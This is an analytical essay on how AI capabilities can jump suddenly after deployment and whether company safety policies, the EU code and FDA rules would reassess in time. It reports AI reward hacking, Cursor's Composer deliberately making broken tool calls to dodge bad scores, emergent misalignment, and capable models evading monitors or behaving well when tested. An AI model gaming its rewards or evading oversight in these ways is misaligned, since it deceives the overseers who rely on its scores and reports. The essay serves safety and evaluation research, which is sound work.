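The developer could have looked for rare successes during the wait. Each step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. A success rate of 0.5%, which would look almost flat on a graph, would produce about four complete solutions per step.

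The same pattern appeared in Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another family, and in Qwen when it trained on REGEX, a different set of Manufactoria problems. In the REGEX run, performance collapsed when training continued long after the jump. A test after the collapse could have cleared the current model even though an earlier saved copy still had the skill.

Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving polygons. The training needed no warm-up, because the model could already solve a few of the problems. The share of problems it fully solved stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%. It could then also solve 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had practised only separately, up from almost none before training. So a jump on the tasks an operator tracks can bring a jump on untracked tasks. The model still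 solved few of the hard variants and almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different kind of motion.

### Would partial credit have given a warning?

In the HAS experiment, the share of test cases passed rose before the share of complete solutions. A drift-based trigger tracking this partial credit could have fired well before the jump. However, the warm-up rewarded partial credit directly, so the result doesn't show that partial credit would rise before a jump without that reward. When Sun and colleagues trained on partial credit alone, it levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 completely correct. As with grokking, testers who responded to the trigger might have cleared the model hundreds of steps before it could do the task.

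The same signal also appeared without a jump. On a harder family called PREPEND, partial credit rose modestly and levelled off, but the model never produced a complete solution.

Partial credit can rise without much progress towards a solution. If a correct program would reject half of the test tapes, a program that rejects every tape passes half the tests without distinguishing between tapes at all. A better metric might give credit only for tests that such a program fails, but somebody would have to understand the task well enough to design that metric.

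The kind of practice also made a large difference. Sun and colleagues gave the model some basic training, then split it into two branches. One was trained on REGEX problems, which involve matching patterns, and the other on COMPR problems, which involve treating colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two families were about equally hard. When both branches moved on to HAS, the REGEX branch mastered it almost completely, while the COMPR branch's success rate stayed low. If a product learns separately for each user, the number of updates to a copy may be a poor indicator of how close that copy is to a jump.

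The training method also affected when the jump came. Reusing earlier successful answers and showing the model which tests it had failed each brought the jump forward, though showing failed tests made training less stable. A lead time measured under one training method may therefore be wrong after a routine change to that method.

### Why learning can stall and then speed up

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a mathematical explanation for these plateaus. They analysed a small transformer that had to apply $n$ operations in the right order and earned a reward only if the final result was correct. The network could already perform each operation, so it only had to learn to pick the right one at each step. Let $s$ be its reliability at each step, after a correction for lucky guesses. For long tasks with many possible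 answers, its chance of success is roughly $s^n$, and the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

$$s^n(1-s).$$

The first factor is the same formula as for the ten-step attack, because training can reinforce only the successes that occur. The second factor shrinks as the network has fewer mistakes left to correct. For a ten-step task, the signal is 71 times stronger at $s=0.9$ than at $s=0.5$.

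Reliability per step, the finer metric that gave the designer a steady signal in the ten-step attack, can here rise slowly and then accelerate, because success speeds up learning. A designer who estimated the maximum speed $v$ from the plateau would set it far too low.

Easier problems can shorten the plateau. Success on short tasks raises $s$, and the network then begins to earn rewards on slightly longer tasks while the short ones still give a learning signal. If the next task is much longer, the network has to become almost perfect on the short ones first. By then the short tasks give very little signal, so training stalls until the network begins to succeed on the long ones.

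Huang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen models to multiply. A 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. Models trained on a mixture of lengths learned longer numbers soon after shorter ones if the gaps between lengths were small. With large gaps, accuracy on the second length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

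A popular product probably receives tasks of nearly every difficulty, so common skills may improve fairly steadily. Ordinary traffic might not include the easier tasks that lead up to a rare dangerous skill, although a malicious user could supply them on purpose. Huang and colleagues varied only task length, and they acknowledge that hard problems can differ from easy ones in many other ways.

Composer's published improvements are small. In a comparison with real users, Jackson and colleagues found that the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These averages are consistent with gradual learning, but a jump in one uncommon skill would barely affect them.

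### When conduct changes but ability doesn't

Further training can also make a model behave worse without making it more capable. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject (medicine, finance or sport). The models gave misaligned answers to questions outside those subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, across 168 questions with eight sampled answers each. Anthropic found that models which learn to cheat for rewards on coding tasks also misbehave in unrelated tests, and the UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced the effect.

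Composer learned a milder form of cheating from its users' sessions. Cursor originally threw out training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. When Composer was likely to fail a task, it began making broken calls on purpose to avoid a bad score. Cursor stopped this by counting broken calls as failures.

These results show that narrow training can affect a model's behavior broadly. They don't show that the change was abrupt, because a model that misbehaves a third of the time after training could have reached that rate gradually.

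A sudden change in behavior can also be mistaken for a capability jump. Suppose a model knows how to carry out an attack but refuses to help, and further training removes the refusal. Its score on an ordinary test could go from 0% to 80% overnight, although it has learned nothing new about attacks. If the last full assessment had included a version without refusal training, the testers would already have counted the skill. The change would still be urgent for the operator because a safeguard has failed, but the capability $c(t)$ wouldn't have changed.

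### One saved skill can complete a chain

A system that stores skills can gain a missing step without weeks of training. It can work out a method in one session, save it, and use it reliably from the next session onwards. Suppose a system performs seven steps of a ten-step attack with 95% reliability and the other three with 5%. It then saves a skill that raises one weak step to 95%, and later does the same for the other two.

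| Weak steps fixed | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009% |
| 1 | 0.17% |
| 2 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 60% |

Each new skill multiplies the chance of success by 19, but only the last one looks like a jump. The first two gains are hard to see in tests of the whole attack, because the system still succeeds only about once in 600 attempts after the first. All three gains would show clearly in separate tests of each step, but not in a measure of how much the store has changed.

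Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system can store what it learns separately for each user or in one store shared by all users. If the store is shared, one person's session could give every copy of the system the last missing skill at once.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed record of an agent improving without changes to its model's weights. The researchers started with a simple coding agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, an agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed an improvement and rewrote its own code. The researchers tested the new agent and, if it could still edit code, added it to an archive. Later rounds could start from any agent in the archive, but were more likely to start from those that performed well and had few descendants.

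After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems from SWE-bench, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had built better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best one. When the researchers kept the agent that wrote the modifications fixed, early gains soon tapered off, so letting that agent improve too seems to have helped.

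The path to the best agent was uneven. Zhang and colleagues describe agent 24 as a key innovation on which many later agents built. At rounds 4 and 56, agents on that path scored lower than their parents, yet their descendants later beat every earlier agent. A tester who saw only one of these lower scores might have dismissed the change as harmless.

It is harder to tell how sudden the individual gains were. The best score so far can only rise in steps, as with Epoch AI's index. The researchers also tested most agents on no more than 60 problems. With 60 problems, the standard error near a 40% success rate is about 6 points, so an apparent gain or dip of a few points could easily be noise. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so an operator who measured once a month could have seen the entire 30-point rise as one jump.

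One comparison reveals a problem for any operator who upgrades the model but keeps its tools. The researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both the original agent and the evolved one:

| Model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Testing the two models in the original agent would have suggested that the upgrade made no difference, but in the evolved agent the upgrade added 9.5 points. If each score comes from 200 independent tasks, that gain is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. Still, testing the new model on its own may not show what it can do with tools and skills that an older model left behind.

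Zhang and colleagues ran these agents in isolated environments and didn't deploy them. The agents also had a benchmark to score every change, whereas a product that saves notes during ordinary work may have no such filter. Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that solved 78.3% of a 60-task SWE-bench sample and 93.3% of Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The systems use different models and task sets, and a final score doesn't show whether the improvement was abrupt.

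### Sudden shifts within one session

A system with fixed weights and no memory can still change as a conversation gets longer. Some of the sudden breakthroughs in *EdgeBench* may have been changes of this kind, but simpler experiments show more of what happens inside the model.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. They traced a random path between neighbouring squares and gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B the words along it, without describing the grid. The model had to continue the list with a word from a square next to the last one. Its score was the total probability it gave to valid neighbours, so it could earn partial credit.

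The score rose slowly at first, then much faster beyond a certain amount of context. The curve bent upward but did not jump vertically. The context needed to reach the bend grew with the size of the grid, following a power law. The researchers compared the curve with what a model would achieve by repeating neighbours it had already seen, and found that repetition didn't explain the result.

The model's internal representations of the words also rearranged themselves to match the grid. Let $h_i$ be the representation of word $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues measured

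$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

which is small when neighbouring words have similar representations. This quantity reached its minimum shortly before the score began to rise quickly. It is therefore a progress measure for learning within a session, but only someone who already knows the grid can calculate it.

A more general monitor could miss the change. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week around a ring in a shuffled order, the two strongest patterns in the model's representations still showed the normal calendar. With enough context, the model's answers followed the shuffled order, but that order appeared only in the third and fourth patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that internal and behavioural changes need not happen together or be equally abrupt.

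*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports how models' conduct changed when they were given up to 128 examples of someone with, for instance, a psychopathic personality answering questions. At first the examples had little effect. The models then quickly adopted the personality, and the change levelled off.

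The researchers explain this as the gradual accumulation of evidence. After $N$ examples, the probability that the model answers in character is approximately

$$p(N)=\sigma\left(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard S-shaped function. The constant $b$ reflects how unlikely the personality was at the start, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less. With invented values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the probability is 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. The expression inside the brackets rises by exactly 2 each time. An operator who monitored the logarithm of the odds, instead of the share of bad answers, would see steady movement long before the behaviour became common.

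The fitted formula matched the models' behaviour very closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on data left out of the fit. Bigelow and colleagues chose the left-out data by strength of steering, a technique that directly changes a model's internal activity. An early warning would require fitting the formula to only the first few examples and predicting the rest of the curve, which they did not do. Their questions also had few possible answers, which made the probability easy to read off.

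Without storage, every session starts from the same model, so a developer can test very long contexts before release. The tests won't cover everything a user might put in the context, but the model won't have changed since testing. This advantage disappears if the system can save what it learned.

### Small differences and several possible endings

Pacchiardi and colleagues use the mathematics of dynamical systems to describe two obstacles to predicting what a learning system will become. One is sensitivity to small differences. Two copies may begin almost identically but drift apart at an exponential rate, as in weather forecasting. If the initial difference is $d_0$ and the rate is $\lambda$, the difference at time $t$ is approximately

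$$d(t)=d_0e^{\lambda t}.$$

Better measurement adds little forecasting time when errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecast's error starts at a thousandth of the largest error the operator can accept and doubles every session. The forecast stays accurate enough for about ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more.

This is a bigger problem for forecasting than for a drift-based trigger, which measures the system as it is now. It still affects the trigger's design, because a developer might estimate how quickly capability can rise from test copies, and a deployed copy with a nearly identical history might improve much faster.

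The other obstacle is that a learning system may have several stable end states, which mathematicians call attractors. A simple example is a quantity $z$ that changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=z-z^3.$$

If $z$ starts at 0.01, it moves to 1 and stays there, but if it starts at −0.01, it moves to −1. If every test run started with a positive $z$, testers would never see it move to −1.

Some training experiments show this kind of split. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning for programming tasks with unreliable grading. The outcome depends on $J$, the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and noise mainly affects how long this takes. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. By the same rule, a product that learns from user approval would improve if users accepted 60%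 of correct code and 50% of faulty code, but swapping those figures would ruin it. This example shows that small changes in feedback can reverse the outcome of learning. It does not show that they can make a system dangerous, because the system here loses ability.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe how other forms of learning might produce attractors. Stored notes can influence which notes the system retrieves and writes next, so an early habit may reinforce itself. A long conversation can lock in a way of behaving. Users can strengthen a pattern by rewarding it, but their reactions could also push the system back towards normal.

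They call both obstacles plausible for systems that learn after release but haven't shown that such systems have them. They also consider the obstacles avoidable and say that experiments must establish how common and severe they are. One pair of diverging copies can demonstrate sensitivity, and one run with a new ending can demonstrate another attractor, but no number of ordinary runs can rule out either obstacle.

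Test runs can at least put an upper bound on the risk. If 300 independent, realistic runs all end safely, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such histories end badly. In a product with a million separately learning copies, 1% would still be 10,000 copies. An attacker could also search for an unusual history that ends badly, so the share could be much higher under attack.

Neither obstacle necessarily produces a capability jump. Two copies can drift apart slowly, and a system can take months to settle into a harmful state, which would leave plenty of time for a trigger to fire. The change may also long outlast the inputs that caused it. That makes it more harmful but also lets an operator who missed the start detect it at the next measurement.

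## How would today's reassessment rules respond to a jump?

Company safety policies, an EU code of practice and the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical software all contain triggers for testing a system again. These rules were written mostly for new releases, not for systems that learn from use. To try them on a hard case, suppose an assistant that learns from its users suddenly passes the danger threshold for biological weapons the day after a scheduled check, and nobody notices. What would make the developer test the assistant again, and when?

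### Anthropic's factor of four

Until February 2026, Anthropic had something close to a drift-based trigger. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company ran quick preliminary assessments of new and existing models. It ran a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed comprehensively. A model met that standard if its performance on automated tests in risky subjects had risen by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the official in charge of the policy ordered a comprehensive assessment.

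Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data, and Anthropic defined it by performance. If a model did as well on the relevant tasks as a baseline model would with four times the training computation, its effective compute had risen fourfold. Anthropic was therefore monitoring a test result expressed in units of computation, and the permitted drift was a factor of four. It planned to track this metric on a weighted mix of datasets in subjects such as coding and science, so a jump in one narrow area of virology might barely have changed it.

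The six-month limit would most naturally have covered what the assistant learned from its users. Anthropic used calendar time for this limit because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and better prompting. In the hard case, the full assessment could start as much as six months after the jump. Anthropic aimed to finish such assessments within about a month, so it could take about seven months to find a change that happened in a day. Still, the rule did apply to models already in use, which suits a system that learns from its users.

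The first version of the policy, from 2023, also included a margin for growth between tests. Anthropic meant its tests to give warning while a model still needed six times more effective compute to reach the threshold, and repeated them each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model that only just passed would therefore still need 1.5 times more at the next test. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic has used as an illustration, closing that gap takes nearly ten weeks. If progress is twice as fast, it takes about five.

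In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. According to its running record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company thought the lapse posed minimal risk because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic therefore accepted the missing buffer on the assumption that there would be no jumps. It dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could yet say with confidence how large the buffer should be.

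At the same time, Anthropic doubled the maximum time between assessments from three months to six. Its teams had found that the three-month cycle led them to prioritize frequent testing over good testing, and one round had still finished three days late. The longer limit is reasonable when capabilities grow slowly, since a rushed test can miss a skill altogether. But if a capability jumps suddenly, it could go undetected for up to three months longer.

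### Risk reports on a calendar

Under the policy now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of applying a fourfold rule. Each report covers all its public models, and its riskier internal ones, as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the assistant's capabilities jump the day after that date, that report will miss the jump. It may be published 30 days later, and the next one six months after that, so the longest delay is again about seven months.

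Anthropic must also publish an analysis of a single model between reports in some circumstances, such as when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The assistant in the hard case is already public, so its jump doesn't meet this condition unless Anthropic treats each update as a new release.

Anthropic has 30 days to publish after it determines that a model used inside the company could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has analysed before. An unnoticed jump therefore doesn't start the 30-day period. The policy also lets Anthropic judge what counts as "significantly" more capable, whereas the old rule had a number.

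The arrangement works better for new models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after version 3.0 of the policy took effect and well before the August Risk Report. Mythos Preview was one of the two models that broke AISI's trend in hacking. The policy has no threshold for hacking; it covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. A model that jumped only in hacking would therefore not cross any of the policy's thresholds, although Anthropic tests for this skill and publishes results in its system cards.

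Finding a jump also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or when all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. It argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed this change among his criticisms of Anthropic, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary flexibility.

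Anthropic can still choose to pause releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause protects the public against whatever the next model can do, but it does nothing about a product that is already on the market and still learning.

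### When the tests run out

A rule based on measured capability needs tests that can still detect an increase, and Anthropic has been running short of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the company's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Because Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling on most of the tests of autonomous work, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

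The next Risk Report, in August, covered Model 2, an internal system that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities." A drift-based trigger tied to those tests would have had the same ceiling problem as one tied to AISI's hacking tasks.

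METR then looked again at the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, this time with access to a large amount of private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even this tentative public judgement came 113 days after 15 July. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the alarm came late without a sudden jump to cause the delay.

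Part of the difficulty is how Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research. The threshold requires either that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with AI's own contribution a plausible cause. The normal rate is the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It takes time to establish that a growth rate has changed, as it did with the break in Epoch AI's index. It helps that Anthropic can act on an expected doubling, but the trigger then depends on a forecast, and forecasters have often been wrong about the pace of AI.

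In a progress report, METR (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of a single model at its release. A periodic assessment would include whatever a system had learned since its release, but a jump just after one assessment would go unexamined until the next. Anthropic has begun to work with "embedded evaluators", outsiders who have access much like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These evaluators are there all the time and don't have to wait for a publication date, so they could shorten the delay considerably if they happen to be looking at the right skill.

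### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind once used effective compute too. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for new tests after every more-than-twofold increase in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The table converts the three companies' compute intervals into time, first using the ninefold annual growth from Anthropic's illustration and then a rate of progress twice as fast.

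| Framework | Increase that calls for a new test | Time at 9× a year | Time at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2× | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 to early 2026 | 4× | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Reassessing after a set increase in compute, rather than on a set date, brings tests sooner when progress speeds up. But it suits learning from experience poorly, because a model can jump with little extra compute. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that made a sudden jump needed three days on 16 processors for a thousand training steps. Even at their full rated speed, the processors could have performed at most about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations in that time. Qwen3 models were pre-trained on roughly 36 trillion tokens, which would take about $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations for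 a model this size, at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The jump therefore needed less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. A developer counting raw compute would have been far below even OpenAI's limit, and one measuring effective compute by test scores would have seen the jump only if the tests included similar problems.

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 relies on events instead. It covers new frontier models, agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if only OpenAI's staff use them), significant changes in how people can use an existing model, and small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Switching on a memory feature could count as a significant change in use, so OpenAI might well assess the assistant that day. A jump three months later would not trigger the same clause, because the ways people can use the assistant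 would not have changed. If the learning arrives as updates to the weights, the clause on unexpected gains fits the case very well, but someone has to measure the gain before it can apply.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closest to meeting the lead-time condition. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert level meant to show that a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. This approach suits steady growth, although the framework doesn't describe its "safety buffer". In the hard case, the buffer's size hardly matters because the assistant passes both the alert level and the danger threshold between two rounds of tests.

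### The EU's trigger points

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and has two mechanisms relevant to sudden capability jumps.

Measure 1.2 calls for light tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. The developer chooses what triggers them, which can be time, training compute, stage of development, the number or type of users, or the tools the model can reach. If the tests or user reports raise concern, the developer has to look more closely or carry out a full risk assessment. Under this measure, a company could build a good drift-based trigger by testing biological skills quickly every night. It could also test general ability once a quarter and defend that choice in its paperwork. The hard case might last a day with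 the nightly test and three months or more with the quarterly one, and either test has to include the right skill.

Measure 7.6 governs the Model Report, in which the developer explains to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a material change in capabilities, has materially undermined that explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. Otherwise, it must finish the assessment within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months.

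How much protection this gives depends on whether an assistant that teaches itself something has undergone a "deliberate change". Cursor decides to ship each new version of Composer without deciding what that version will have learned. If shipping is the deliberate act, a version with a materially new capability needs a full assessment first, which would stop the jump from reaching users if someone recognised it. But one version every five hours would mean nearly 900 versions in six months, and no developer could fully assess each one. The company would have to use quick tests to decide which changes were material, so the strict rule for deliberate changes would depend on the same light tests as Measure 1.2.

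An assistant that saves notes is even harder to classify, because it can change without the developer releasing anything. One could argue that turning on the memory was the deliberate change, so the assessment beforehand should have covered whatever the assistant might foreseeably learn. That reading seems more sensible, since the developer chose to sell a product that changes, but no assessment can cover every skill that millions of sessions might produce. If each new note instead counts as an unplanned change, the developer's duty begins only when it becomes aware of the problem, so the rule's own design makes the alarm late in the hard case.

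The six-month update is the backstop, but a developer can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and tools haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The exception for unchanged capabilities saves pointless work on a frozen model, but it is risky for a learning system because a developer that hasn't looked for new skills may sincerely believe there are none.

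Some learning products may fall outside these duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The jump that Sun and colleagues reported needed less than a hundredth of the original training compute.

### Medical devices that learn

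The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a version of this problem in medical software. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to submit a new application first, which would make regular retraining impractical. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes what it intends to change, how it will retrain and test the software, and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals.

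Suppose the device looks for strokes on brain scans, and the plan lets the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals as long as it still finds at least 95% of strokes. The manufacturer tests each retrained version and releases it only if it passes. Testing every version removes the delay between checks, so the manufacturer would catch a sudden decline in anything the test measures before release. None of the rules for frontier models sets out such a routine for every small update.

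A plan of this kind would still do little about a dangerous new skill. The 95% is a minimum, so a version that had unexpectedly become far better would pass easily. Cursor's tests for regressions have the same limitation. This is acceptable for a stroke detector, because the software couldn't learn to do much else. A general assistant would need upper limits on its dangerous skills as well as lower limits on its useful ones. It would also have to learn in separate updates that somebody could hold back. An assistant that writes a note and uses it an hour later doesn't learn that way.

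### Safety by incapacity

How much harm a jump does depends partly on why people thought the system was safe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of the risk that AI systems with wide access to important work might sabotage that work. The October review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

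The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

The same kind of reasoning appears in earlier assessments. In a pilot review of Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) considered it unlikely that the model was doing misaligned reasoning that the tests didn't show, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. An earlier safety argument from Anthropic relied in part on its models' limited ability to handle long software tasks. The first of eight claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

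A rough model shows why this matters. Let $q$ be the chance that a system would attempt serious sabotage, $a$ the chance that it has the ability to succeed, and $u$ the chance that monitoring and other safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the overall risk is

$$q \times a \times u.$$

Two hypothetical systems each have a risk of 0.05%. The first system's developer can't say much about its motives but believes it isn't capable of sabotage, so $q$ is 10%, $a$ is 1% and $u$ is 50%. The second system is quite capable and has no effective safeguards, but there is excellent evidence that it wouldn't try sabotage, so $q$ is 0.1%, $a$ is 50% and $u$ is 100%. If a jump raises $a$ to 80% in both, the first system's risk rises to 4%, eighty times what it was, while the second's rises to 0.08%.

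The real increase could be larger, because the three numbers aren't independent. A system that suddenly becomes better at covert work may also be better at evading monitors that were good enough for its weaker predecessor, and at behaving well when it recognises a test. In the August report, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. The other main support for its conclusion is its view that such misalignment is very unlikely, which METR's reviewers found much less convincing.

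Developers have good reasons to argue from incapacity while it lasts. Testers can watch a model fail at a task, but nobody has a dependable test of what a model would do if it were sure it wouldn't be caught. A developer that sees the incapacity eroding gradually also has time to improve its safeguards, but a jump takes that time away.

Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August argument that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A developer knows when it has built a larger model and can test it before relying on the old argument. But an assistant that learns from its users could invalidate the argument during deployment, with no new model to prompt anyone to check.

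## What should triggers look like if jumps can happen?

Suppose an operator runs a quick probe of one dangerous skill every week. A full reassessment takes two weeks, and putting safeguards in place takes another week. In the worst case, the score passes the alert level just after a probe, so the operator needs 7 + 14 + 7 = 28 days of lead time. If the score never grows by more than 0.5 points a week, it can rise by at most 2 points in that time. An alert level 2 points below the danger threshold, lowered further to allow for noise in the probe, is then early enough.

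Suppose the score can also jump by 20 points in three days. The jump can come at any time during the 28 days, so the margin has to be nearly 22 points to cover both the jump and ordinary growth. If jumps could follow one another immediately, nine could fit in the 28 days, and no margin on a 100-point scale would be wide enough.

The wider margin keeps the alarm on most of the time. If the danger threshold is 50 points and a system starts at 20 and gains 0.5 points a week, the alarm goes off after 56 weeks with a 2-point margin and after 20 weeks, at a score of 30, with a 20-point margin. In the second case, testers reassess the system, find it well short of dangerous and clear it, but the permitted drift is now zero, so the next probe sets off the alarm again. If no jump comes, this continues for the 40 weeks the system takes to reach the threshold.

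Reacting faster helps more than widening the margin. If the operator freezes learning as soon as the alarm goes off, the system can't improve during the reassessment, and the margin only has to cover the gain between probes. If a jump raises the score evenly over three days, daily probes need a margin of about 7 points and hourly probes about 0.3. But when one saved skill completes an attack, the score rises in a single step, and even hourly probes give no warning.

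The table compares six designs in three situations: smooth growth, a jump that follows some measurable progress, and a jump that follows none.

| Design | Smooth growth | Jump after measurable progress | Jump without it | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted probe with partial credit | Early warning | Early warning, if the probe scores that progress | Alarm after the jump | Tried in research and before release |
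| Repeated sampling | Earlier warning | Warning while successes are still rare | Alarm after the jump | Tried in research |
| Testing a copy that is ahead | Early warning | Early warning | Early warning, if the copy jumps first | Proposed; parts tried |
| Holding updates until tested | No warning needed | No warning needed | No warning needed, if the test covers the skill | Tried, but rarely for dangerous skills |
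| Calendar checks | Alarm by the next date | Alarm by the next date | Alarm by the next date | In force |
| Safeguards installed early | Less harm before the alarm | Less harm before the alarm | Less harm before the alarm | In use |

### Probes that measure the steps

A targeted probe with partial credit is the obvious starting point, because a broad average can hide a single skill. Choosing the probe's tasks is easier if testers first decide what would count as proof of danger. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests writing down a "limit eval" for each dangerous capability, meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, the AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. Testers can then design quick probes of skills that the limit eval requires.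 A system that fails one of these probes would probably fail the limit eval too.

The limit eval is also a backstop if capabilities advance quickly. After a large jump, a system may get full marks on every quick probe, which shows that its capabilities exceed what the probes can measure, but not by how much. If a system does well on the limit eval, Karnofsky would assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, because no practical test remains that could rule it out.

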